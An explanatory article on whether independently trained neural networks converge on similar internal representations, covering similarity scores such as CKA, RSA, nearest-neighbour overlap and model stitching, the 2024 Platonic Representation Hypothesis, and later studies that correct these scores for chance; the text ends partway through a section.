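# Do independently trained AI models converge on the same internal representations?

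## What a representation is and how two networks are compared

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise what they process in similar ways. Two image classifiers with different designs, training photographs and random starting weights may both place pictures of dogs near pictures of wolves and far from pictures of lorries. Researchers have measured this similarity in image models since about 2014, and later in models of language, sound and video. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim about it, that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, much of what people learn about the inside of one model should apply to others. Testing the claim requires a definition of "similar", and the available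 definitions do not always agree.

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The results from all the units form a new list, which the next layer processes in the same way. The last list contains the network's answer, a score for every possible label or, in a language model, for every possible next piece of text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to improve the answers, without specifying what the lists in between should contain.

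A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for it. Formally, a representation is a function f that assigns a vector f(x) of d numbers to every input x, where d is the width of the layer. We can picture each f(x) as a point in d-dimensional space.

### Why the raw numbers do not match

If unit 17 of one network responds strongly to a photograph of a cat and unit 17 of another does not, the two networks may still have the same representation, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. As Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Convergent Learning*, reordering a layer's units, and their outgoing weights to match, does not change the network's behaviour. Rotating the axes of the space can be just as harmless. If a layer's vectors go next into a weighted sum, one can rotate every vector, apply the reverse rotation to the weights,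 and get the same sums. Layers can also differ in width, and a list of 256 numbers cannot be compared entry by entry with a list of 4,096.

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) demonstrated the mismatch by feeding the output of one image classifier's early layers directly into the later layers of another. The hybrid misclassified more than 99% of test images, compared with 43% for the intact classifier.

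The usual way round this is to compare relations between inputs instead of coordinates. The kernel of a representation is the table of similarities that it assigns to every pair of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. With n inputs, every network yields an n-by-n table, whatever its width, and reordering the units or rotating the axes leaves the table unchanged. Comparing two networks then means comparing their tables. Many papers call the result "alignment", which is unrelated to the use of that word for making AI systems pursue intended aims.

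### Three scores and what each ignores

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest relations. Fix a gallery, meaning the set of n inputs among which to look for neighbours, and a number k. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k inputs nearest to it in network A and N_B(i) the k nearest in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

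The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score runs from 0 to 1. It depends only on which k inputs are closest to each input, not on their order or exact distances, so stretching the space doesn't change the score if every set of neighbours stays the same. Two unrelated networks still share some neighbours by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the expected overlap as k/(n−1), where n is the number of inputs. With k = 10, a score of 0.1 is about the chance level with 100 inputs and about a hundred times the chance level with 10,000.

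Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, compares the whole tables. Write the first network's representations as a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the second network to get Y. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator collects the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, up to a constant that cancels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought CKA into this field, showed that the same number comes from multiplying the two centred kernels entry by entry and adding up. CKA is in effect the cosine of the angle between two tables. It ignores shifts, rotations, reflections, reordering of units and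 uniform scaling, but it changes when one direction stretches more than another.

The sensitivity to uneven stretching was deliberate. Older scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are unchanged by any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any score with that property gives the same value to all generic representations of that width. With that many dimensions, a linear map can move the inputs to almost any arrangement. The paper also argued that the amount of variation along each direction carries information, since networks trained from different random starts tend to share the directions with the most variation.

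RSA, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. For each network, list the distances between all n(n−1)/2 pairs of inputs, replace every distance by its rank in the list, and correlate the two lists of ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(D_A), rank(D_B))

This score depends only on the order of the distances, so squaring every distance has no effect. Like CKA, RSA uses all pairs, including pairs of unrelated items. Huh and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much.

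### Five inputs, worked by hand

Take four imaginary networks whose chosen layer has only one unit, so that each places its inputs along a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Network B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Network C | 0 | 3 | 7 | 18 | 27 |
| Network D | 0 | 2 | 5 | 111 | 112 |

Start with A and B. The two nearest neighbours of each input, closest first, are:

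| Input | In A | In B | Shared at k = 1 | Shared at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | horse, dog | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | cat, horse | horse, cat | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Horse | dog, cat | cat, dog | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Car | lorry, horse | lorry, dog | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Lorry | car, horse | car, dog | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

At k = 1 the overlap is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. At k = 2 it is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.8. Chance alone would give 0.25 and 0.5, which is so high that a gallery of five is far too small for a real comparison, but the arithmetic is the same for a gallery of a thousand.

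CKA first subtracts each network's average position, so A becomes (−6, −4, −1, 5, 6) and B becomes (−5, −1, −4, 4, 6). The products of matching entries add up to 94, and the squares add up to 114 for A and 94 for B, so CKA = 94² / (114 × 94) ≈ 0.82. RSA ranks the ten distances in each network and correlates the ranks, which gives 0.78.

Network C distorts the distances in A, but every input keeps the same nearest neighbour and the same two nearest neighbours, so the overlap between A and C is exactly 1 at both settings. Car and lorry are the closest pair in A, 1 apart, but in C they are 9 apart, further than any two animals. In network D, the animals are where they are in A, but both vehicles are a hundred units away.

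| Compared with A | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 2 | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Network C | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Network D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

D is closer to A than C is by RSA, C is closer by CKA, and neighbour overlap gives C and D the same score. All three results are valid, so a claim that networks are converging is incomplete without the name of the score used and, for neighbour overlap, the values of k and the gallery. Raw scores also need a correction for chance, such as null calibration, which uses the score that remains after shuffling one network's inputs.

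### Stitching: can one network use another's representation?

All of these scores compare positions. Stitching asks for something more practical. Take the first ℓ layers of network B and the layers after ℓ of network A, freeze both, and put a simple trainable map s between them, usually a linear one. Then train only s on A's task. In the version that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, set out, the result is a penalty:

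penalty = minₛ L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ B₍≤ℓ₎) − L(A)

L is the loss, for instance the error rate on test images, and the small circles mean "applied after". A penalty of 3% means that replacing A's early layers with B's lowers accuracy by three percentage points. The map has to stay simple, or it will learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained network with random weights and got a high penalty, especially at later layers.

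CKA, which compares geometry, and stitching, which tests use, can disagree in either direction. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers CKA, but the stitching map can discard them. Scrambling the positions of the pixels leaves CKA unchanged but destroys the spatial layout that an image network relies on, and a stitching map that treats every position alike cannot restore it. Stitching results can also depend on direction, since network A may work well with B's layers even when B works badly with A's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that such asymmetry is frequent and concludes that a test in one direction is not enough.

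The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) classifies scores based on internal activity as representational measures and scores based on outputs as functional measures, and describes each as a partial view. The two kinds of measure are related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel similarity to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity* finds that CKA and RSA correlate strongly with a stitching-based score whose map can only rotate and rescale. Measured similarity rises if the map can be any linear transformation plus a shift, so it depends partly on how flexible the map is.

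### What researchers knew before 2024

Lenc and Vedaldi invented stitching to find out whether differently trained networks hold the same visual information. They started with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 that had a 43% error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its first layer with the first layer of each of three other networks, the donors, using a learned map to connect it to the rest of AlexNet. The error stayed at 43%. From the third layer on, the donor's training data mattered increasingly, suggesting that early layers are generic and later ones more specialised. Stitching at the third layer raised the error to 46% when the donor had also trained on ImageNet and to 50% when it had trained on pictures of places. At the fifth layer, the errors were 50% and 65% respectively.

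Li and colleagues compared networks unit by unit. They trained four networks of the same AlexNet-like design on ImageNet, changing only the random initialization, and all four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activity correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so the networks shared some features, but one network had also learned features that another had not. Groups of units also tended to span the same low-dimensional subspaces along different axes, which is a good reason to compare the geometry of representations rather than matching individual units.

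Kornblith and colleagues tested the similarity scores themselves. They trained ten identical networks from different random starts, then used each score to find which layer of one network was most similar to a given layer of another. The best match should be the layer at the same depth. On a small image classifier with ten layers, the match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and 1.4% with the average CCA correlation. On transformers, the design behind today's language models, all the scores did reasonably well. Using CKA, they also found that wider networks were more alike, and that networks trained on different images had similar early layers but different later ones.

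Bansal and colleagues then framed the question as a choice between two extremes, which became its best-known form. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network is different inside and no two are compatible. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks are alike. Their results strongly favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. Networks with the same design but different random starts could swap layers at any depth with little loss in performance. So could networks trained on labels and networks that had learned their features from unlabelled images. In one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%, so the CKA scores alone might have suggested that some layers had little in common. Layers from better networks also improved weaker ones, although theory doesn't guarantee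 that a better network's features will suit a weaker network. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. These experiments all used image classifiers, and nearly all the pairs shared an architecture.

Later results cast doubt on this interpretation. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to read handwritten digits in greyscale. They joined the first to the second and trained the map between them on colour patches, which contain no digits. The combined network scored 100%, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. Replacing the colour network's output with random noise in ten clusters also worked. Apparently the map needs only ten separable groups that it can move to the positions the later layers classify as the ten digits. This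 experiment departs from the earlier protocol by training the map on a different task from the receiving network's. But under the earlier protocol, too, a network that classified by colour passed as compatible with one that classified by shape, possibly because it still passed on some information about shape.

A reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), blames the standard test, which checks whether the later layers can use a representation but not which differences between inputs each network ignores. I think both sides are fair, and that low penalties are therefore evidence of compatibility but only weak evidence of shared content, especially in late layers, where the inputs have already been sorted into classes. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) points out that geometric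 scores such as CKA do not identify which features two networks share, and that being able to translate between two representations does not guarantee that their concepts match one to one.

### Three questions to keep apart

Similarity scores can show whether networks become more similar as they grow larger and more capable, provided a given score means the same thing for small networks as for large ones.

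Huh and colleagues claim that networks are becoming more similar and that they are approaching a single limit. The second claim is much stronger, because similarity scores can rise for years and then level off far below 1, or networks can form several groups, with similarity only inside each group. Even two networks with a perfect score may differ, as networks A and C did when they had identical neighbours but different distances.

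Such a limit might not include goals. A representation captures information a network has extracted from its input, and later stages determine what the system does with that information. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to tell animals from objects, and the first half of its layers worked about as well in a ten-class network as that network's own first half. Labels are not goals, but a similar separation is possible in a system that acts. Two such systems could share a world model, the part that predicts what will happen, and still prefer different outcomes.

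## The 2024 comparison of image and language models

In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola began meeting at MIT to discuss what happens inside neural networks as they grow. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), researchers knew by then that larger models trained on more data did better at many tasks, but they didn't know why. The meetings led to a position paper, which is a paper that argues for a view, at ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

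Huh and colleagues hypothesise that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when their objectives, training data and modalities differ. By this they mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, or which events happen and how often they occur together. For example, a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" both originate from apples. On this view, a network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text must both model the same world to predict their data well. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

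The claim that networks converge on a shared world model goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful networks are alike for whatever reason. Two networks trained on the same photographs might become similar by learning the quirks of that collection. Similarity between networks with different training sets is better evidence of a shared world model, and similarity between an image model and a language model is better still, because the two take different kinds of input.

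### Stronger vision models resemble one another

Huh and colleagues began with 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained by several methods. Sixty were ResNets, an older design, trained contrastively. In contrastive training, a network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures. The last model was a ResNet with random weights.

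The team tested each model on the 19 tasks in VTAB, a benchmark of natural, specialised and artificial images, by freezing the model and training a linear classifier on its representations for each task. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. The researchers then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 images from Places-365, a dataset of place photographs.

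Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. On a two-dimensional map of all 78 models, the strong ones formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered around it.

The mix of models in the collection allows another explanation. Fifty-six of the ResNets were trained on realistic or synthetic image sets built by earlier researchers, some of them quite unlike ordinary photographs. Models trained on ordinary photographs probably fill the upper groups. If so, they may resemble one another partly because their training images were similar.

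### Pictures against captions

A comparison across modalities avoids that problem. It needs pairs of inputs with the same subject, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. They gave the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, which produced two tables of similarities between the same items.

If the pictures nearest to picture 12 were numbers 40, 77 and 305, the team checked whether captions 40, 77 and 305 were also among the nearest to caption 12. They again used the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10). For each language-model layer they averaged the vectors of all the words in a caption, and for each vision layer they used the single vector that summarises the whole image. They couldn't know in advance which layers would correspond, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best score.

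The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained in five ways. The language models, 11 of them by Quanta Magazine's count, came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Huh and colleagues measured language skill by bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, which is lower for models that predict the text better.

The language models' similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with their language skill, and larger vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, was more similar to the language models than vision models trained on images alone. This similarity fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification.

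But the scores reached only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. On average, fewer than two of the ten captions nearest to a given caption belonged to the ten pictures nearest to its picture. Picking the best of many layer pairs also raises the score a little, even for unrelated networks, because the highest of many noisy values is above their average.

The result also depended on the choice of measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even within one modality. When they restricted a CKA-like score to each item's k nearest neighbours, the trend was clear for small k and faded as k grew. Using only a caption's last word-piece, instead of the average over the caption, gave no strong signal. The original evidence was therefore mainly about which items are close together and much less about the overall layout, though this does not make the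 trend spurious.

If models are converging on an accurate picture of reality, language models that are more similar to a vision model should do better on other language tasks. Huh and colleagues checked this on two benchmarks, using DINOv2 as the vision model and adding newer language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, rose linearly with similarity. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed low over much of the range and then climbed. The mathematics result has not held up well. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models on a different set of captioned images. Similarity correlated strongly with scores on ARC, a set of science questions (r = 0.73), but not significantly with GSM8K.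 They suggest that ARC draws on knowledge about the world that pictures also contain, while arithmetic reasoning depends less on it. These correlations don't show whether the shared representation improves performance or whether better models simply have both higher similarity and higher scores.

Huh and colleagues also tested whether short captions were lowering the scores. They point out on their project page that a reader cannot tell from the word "apple" whether the fruit is red or green. They took images with very detailed descriptions, had a language model summarise each description at several lengths, and measured similarity again. Longer captions gave higher scores. Since the images stayed the same, this is good evidence that part of the gap comes from information missing from the captions.

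A smaller study looked at colour. The team counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and treated colours that occurred together more often than chance as similar. For language, they used the distances between 20 colour words in two text models. When arranged in three dimensions, both sets of distances gave layouts close to a standard map of how people perceive colour. Because the image side used a table of counts rather than a trained network, the result is more direct evidence that the two kinds of data contain the same structure than that networks find it. The paper also derives the table of similarities that certain networks would learn in an idealised world.

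### Why should networks converge at all?

Training can be written as a search:

f* = argmin over f in F of E[L(f, x)] + R(f)

F is the set of functions that the network can compute, L is its error on an example x, E is the average over the training data, and R is any preference for simpler functions. Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. More tasks and data make it harder to keep L low, larger networks have a larger F, and R favours the simple solutions among those that fit. As stated, these arguments imply fewer solutions or a greater chance of a shared one, but convergence to a single endpoint requires further assumptions.

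### Many tasks leave few solutions

Every task rules out the representations that cannot support it. If Sᵢ is the set of representations good enough for task i, a network that must do all N tasks needs a representation in the overlap S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N. Adding a task can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. More data has the same effect because every example is another constraint, and predicting text amounts to doing many tasks at once. Cao and Yamins gave the philosophical version of this idea, that harder goals can be reached in fewer ways, the name "contravariance principle".

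Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested convergence in a miniature world of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers were trained on code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross, but never on the coordinates. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities quite differently. Networks trained on two or three tasks each were much more alike, even when they had no task in common, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. The single-task networks were also accurate at nearly all the tasks, so good performance alone does not explain the difference.

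This is the clearest support for the many-tasks argument, though it covers only one architecture and one kind of input, and all seven tasks were functions of the same coordinates. Similarity in those layers hardly rose when each network was trained on three tasks instead of two. With only seven tasks available, two networks that share none can be trained on at most three each, so the experiment cannot show whether more tasks would raise similarity above 0.85.

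There is also reason to expect that tasks alone will never single out one geometry. Suppose the answer to every task is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If we double the first number in every vector and halve the weight each task gives it, every answer stays the same, however many tasks there are. But inputs that differ in the first number are now further apart, and some will have new nearest neighbours. Something other than the tasks has to rule out such variants for one geometry to remain.

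In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) worked out conditions under which two networks whose final layers match up to a linear map also match in their earlier layers. Neither network can have redundant units, and the task must be hard enough to make real use of each unit's nonlinear step. The earlier layers then match unit by unit, apart from rescaling, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi say the assumption of no redundancy still needs to be checked, and large networks often compress well, which suggests that they have many redundant units. If one network has more copies of some units than another, RSA can differ widely even though the units themselves are the same. In transformers, the unit-by-unit match holds only inside the blocks that make up each layer. Comparisons of language models usually measure the running sum that passes from layer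 to layer, which matches only up to a linear map, and a linear map can change which inputs are neighbours.

### Larger models reach the optimum

Suppose one representation is the best possible for a given objective. A small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks with different designs will learn different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to be able to compute the best representation, and better training makes them more likely to find it. Huh and colleagues extend this argument to networks with different objectives, provided the objectives have similar optima.

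The argument assumes a single optimum. It also assumes that a network with nearly optimal performance has a nearly optimal representation, which is false in general. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss while their representations remain far from any linear transformation of each other.

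Their construction starts with a classifier that has one arrow for each label, with its representations of the inputs for that label clustered around the arrow. They build a second classifier by rearranging the arrows among the labels and moving each cluster with its arrow, so cats may move from beside dogs to beside lorries. Lengthening all the arrows makes both classifiers more confident in the right label, so both losses approach zero while the layouts stay different. If the two classifiers gave exactly the same probabilities to every label, including the wrong ones, their representations would have to match up to a linear map, under a mild condition on variety. But once a classifier is confident, the small probabilities it gives to wrong labels contribute almost nothing to the loss.

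The theorem concerns what can happen, and Nielsen and colleagues found that it sometimes does happen in image classifiers, which had clearly dissimilar representations despite performing similarly well. In tests on artificial data, however, wider networks had more similar representations, as Huh and colleagues would predict. Size therefore seems to make representations more similar, but probably not because good performance requires a particular one. The training process may instead determine which representation a network learns. For a simplified class of linear networks, Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, showed that the standard training method arrives at a solution with a shared representation, even though most optimal solutions lack one.

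### Networks prefer simple solutions

Huh and colleagues argue that networks favour simple fits, and that this preference gets stronger with size. This is their answer to the objection that greater size could just as well drive networks apart, because a network with a billion weights can fit the same data in far more ways than one with a million. Engineers create some of this preference deliberately, for example by penalising large weights, but some of it appears without any such penalty.

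Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the general idea with a polynomial that has many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. Given points on a straight line, the polynomial could pass through all of them in countless wiggly ways, but the penalty selects the line. Wilson also notes that large networks fit their data well and still compress to small files. In an experiment described in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), forecasting models could continue a series in a simple or a complex way, and larger models were more strongly biased toward the simple continuation.

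A preference for simple solutions could rule out the stretched variants described earlier, since they need different weights and one version will usually be simpler than the rest. But it leads to a single solution only if one solution is the simplest and different networks tend toward that same one.

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied machines with hidden states that take in actions and produce observations, as a formal stand-in for world models. Some simple patterns of behaviour have several implementations that do not map onto one another even approximately, so they have no single smallest version. A unique smallest version does exist if we restrict the type of machine, for instance to those whose next state is fully determined by the current state, the action and the observation. Cifuentes proves that this uniqueness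 still holds when behaviour differs slightly, which matters because no two networks learn exactly the same thing. Whether large networks contain machines of the restricted type is an empirical question.

What counts as simple also depends on how a network is built. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes much of the preference for simple solutions to architecture, especially ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero. Replacing ReLU with functions learned for each dataset led to more complex solutions and better results on several kinds of task, including tabular data and algorithmic problems. The amount of data matters too. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, in which a more complicated rule is worth its extra length only if it shortens the description of enough examples.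 In their tests, networks relied on simple but misleading shortcuts when trained on few examples, and learned complex features when trained on more. Two networks with the same preference may therefore learn different things if one has seen much less data, though this would matter less and less if both had ample data about the same world.

Of the three causes, simplicity is the most likely to narrow the many representations that work equally well down to one. But its key assumption, that models of different designs share a standard of simplicity, has less evidence behind it than the key assumptions of the other two.

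### The authors' own reservations

Huh and colleagues list several limits. The most basic is that some information exists in only one modality. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and ask how a picture would express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument strictly applies only if each kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying event. Otherwise, they expect similarity to rise only to a cap set by how much information the two inputs share and by the models' capacity. If the cap is low, image and language models could each become excellent and still never have the same representation.

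They also restrict the claim to systems that must do many things. A program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and the most efficient solution to a narrow job may be a shortcut that doesn't reflect reality. They had not yet seen comparable convergence in robotics, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the training data. Networks may also be alike because the people who build them make similar choices. Many researchers want systems that reason like people, and nearly all favour designs that run well on existing chips. The cross-modal test does not show whether the similarity comes from these choices or from modelling the same reality, because every vision and language model in it was a transformer.

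Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a set of real differences. Herbst and colleagues have since provided points of comparison, using the same k and the same gallery size of 1,024.

| Comparison | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.01 |
| Image and language models, Wikipedia captions, 2024 | up to 0.16 |
| Newer image and language models, Wikipedia captions, 2026 | 0.14 |
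| Newer image and language models, better captions | above 0.3 |
| Two language models, Wikipedia captions | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models, Wikipedia images | 0.54 |

Even two models of the same modality agree on only about half of their neighbours, so a realistic ceiling is nearer 0.5 than 1. By that standard, 0.16 is modest, and the scores with better captions are respectable. They are higher than those of CLIP, whose image and text halves were trained to match. Some of what the models don't share does look like noise or detail peculiar to one modality. When Herbst and colleagues discarded the directions with the least variation and kept only 40% of the total variation, the overlap held steady or improved slightly for most models. But better captions have not closed the gap between 0.3 and 0.5.

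### Reception

Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the community thought the hypothesis obvious and the other half thought it "obviously wrong". Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, doubts it. He objects that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most of what we encounter is hard to translate, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. The captions are short and noisy, so the test was less favourable to the hypothesis than he implies, but they were still written to describe pictures, unlike most text.

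Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models at the University of Chicago, made the related point that a result on one dataset may not carry over to a more unusual one. Isola accepts that the question is unsettled, but finds the cases where models converge more compelling than those where they may not, because science looks for universals. Focusing on those cases is a sensible way to look for an explanation, but judging how general the convergence is requires giving the failures as much weight as the successes. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia doubted that any simple account could cover systems with a trillion parameters.

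Efros has since taken part in a direct test, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). It found that the link between language models' skill and their similarity to vision models weakened as the set of items being compared grew. Gröger and colleagues found that, after correcting for the similarity expected by chance, only the similarity of local neighbourhoods still rose with scale.

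## Whether the trend survives better measurement

In the 2024 comparison, the similarity between image and language models was low, but it rose with the language models' skill. That rise was the main evidence for convergence. In 2026, four research teams measured the trend again and reached four different conclusions, although they largely used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions and the same families of models. Much, but not all, of their disagreement is about the scores.

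### Why larger networks score higher by chance

CKA can overstate how similar two networks are. Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and each gives every input a vector of d random numbers. Random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular to one another, so each network's kernel has large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else. Because both kernels have this pattern, CKA in this toy case is about d/(n + d) for n inputs, rather than close to 0. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for networks 256 units wide and 0.8 for networks 4,096 units wide.

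Gröger and colleagues showed that the chance level of CKA is of order d/n, where d is the network's width and n is the number of inputs, and that the same inflation occurs when the networks do share something. In the 2024 comparison, widths ranged from about n/5 to 8n, so CKA could have risen with model size even between unrelated models. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n−1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend on width.

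Depth has an effect too, because the chance gain from reporting the best layer pair grows with the number of pairs. A 12-layer and a 24-layer network offer 288 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer and a 60-layer network offer 2,400. Gröger and colleagues give an upper bound on the expected best score between unrelated networks:

μ + C · σ · √(log M)

Here μ is the average chance score, σ is the size of the random fluctuations, M is the number of layer pairs, and C is a constant. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, so going from 288 pairs to 2,400 raises the second term by only about 17%. But deep networks are usually also wide, which raises μ.

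### Correcting with shuffled captions

Null calibration measures the chance level directly. Leave the pictures in order and shuffle the captions, so that picture 12 goes with caption 803. Whatever similarity remains cannot come from a match in content. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with the same shuffle throughout, and keep the best one, exactly as in the real comparison. After 200 shuffles there are 200 chance scores and one real score. Sort all 201, and take the 191st, at the 95% mark, as the threshold τ. The calibrated score is then

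s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

where s is the real score and s_max the highest possible one, usually 1. To take invented numbers, suppose a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Its calibrated score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A pair of larger models has a CKA of 0.70 but a threshold of 0.65, which gives 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.14. The raw score went up with size and the calibrated score went down.

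The shuffling has to include the step that picks the best layer pair. In tests on random data, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best still gave deeper networks an advantage, but calibrating the maximum score across all pairs removed it.

They then applied the method to 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models from the 2024 study, and correlated each score with the language models' capability. Procrustes similarity, in the table below, is calculated by rotating one network's points to match the other's as closely as possible and measuring the remaining gap.

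| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, the trend in neighbour overlap remained, but a variant of CKA that gives most weight to nearby items showed no similarity. The models therefore seemed to place the same items near each other, but at different distances. Video encoders gave a similar result, although only the two largest showed a clear rise in neighbour overlap.

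Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relations. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who discussed relations in his *Categories*. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and follows from it, because two networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but networks with the same neighbours can have different distances. They call it a refinement, not a refutation, and acknowledge that a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence does not prove that there is none. A correlation of 0.45 is also well above zero.

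Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, question whether random vectors are a good guide to why width raises similarity. In their model, a network represents an item by adding up one direction for each of its attributes, such as "red" or "edible". A wider network can keep these directions closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less and the structure that all networks share is clearer. When they extracted such directions from 30 models, they found them closer to perpendicular in wider models, but the vectors for whole inputs were not. So wider networks may really be more alike. This is a fair objection to treating every effect of width as spurious, but it doesn't undermine the shuffling, which uses the real networks' vectors and subtracts only the similarity that remains when the pairs no longer match.

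The same model could explain the Aristotelian pattern. If all networks record the same attributes for an item but weight them differently, two items that share most of their attributes will be close in every network, though the exact distance between them will vary. Scarce data would add noise. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones, as one would expect if more examples reduce noise.

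### When the correction reverses the trend

The sharpest reply to Gröger and colleagues concerns the step in which they calibrate the best score over all layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer. It depends on the effective dimension P of each layer, roughly the number of directions over which its vectors spread:

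chance CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1)

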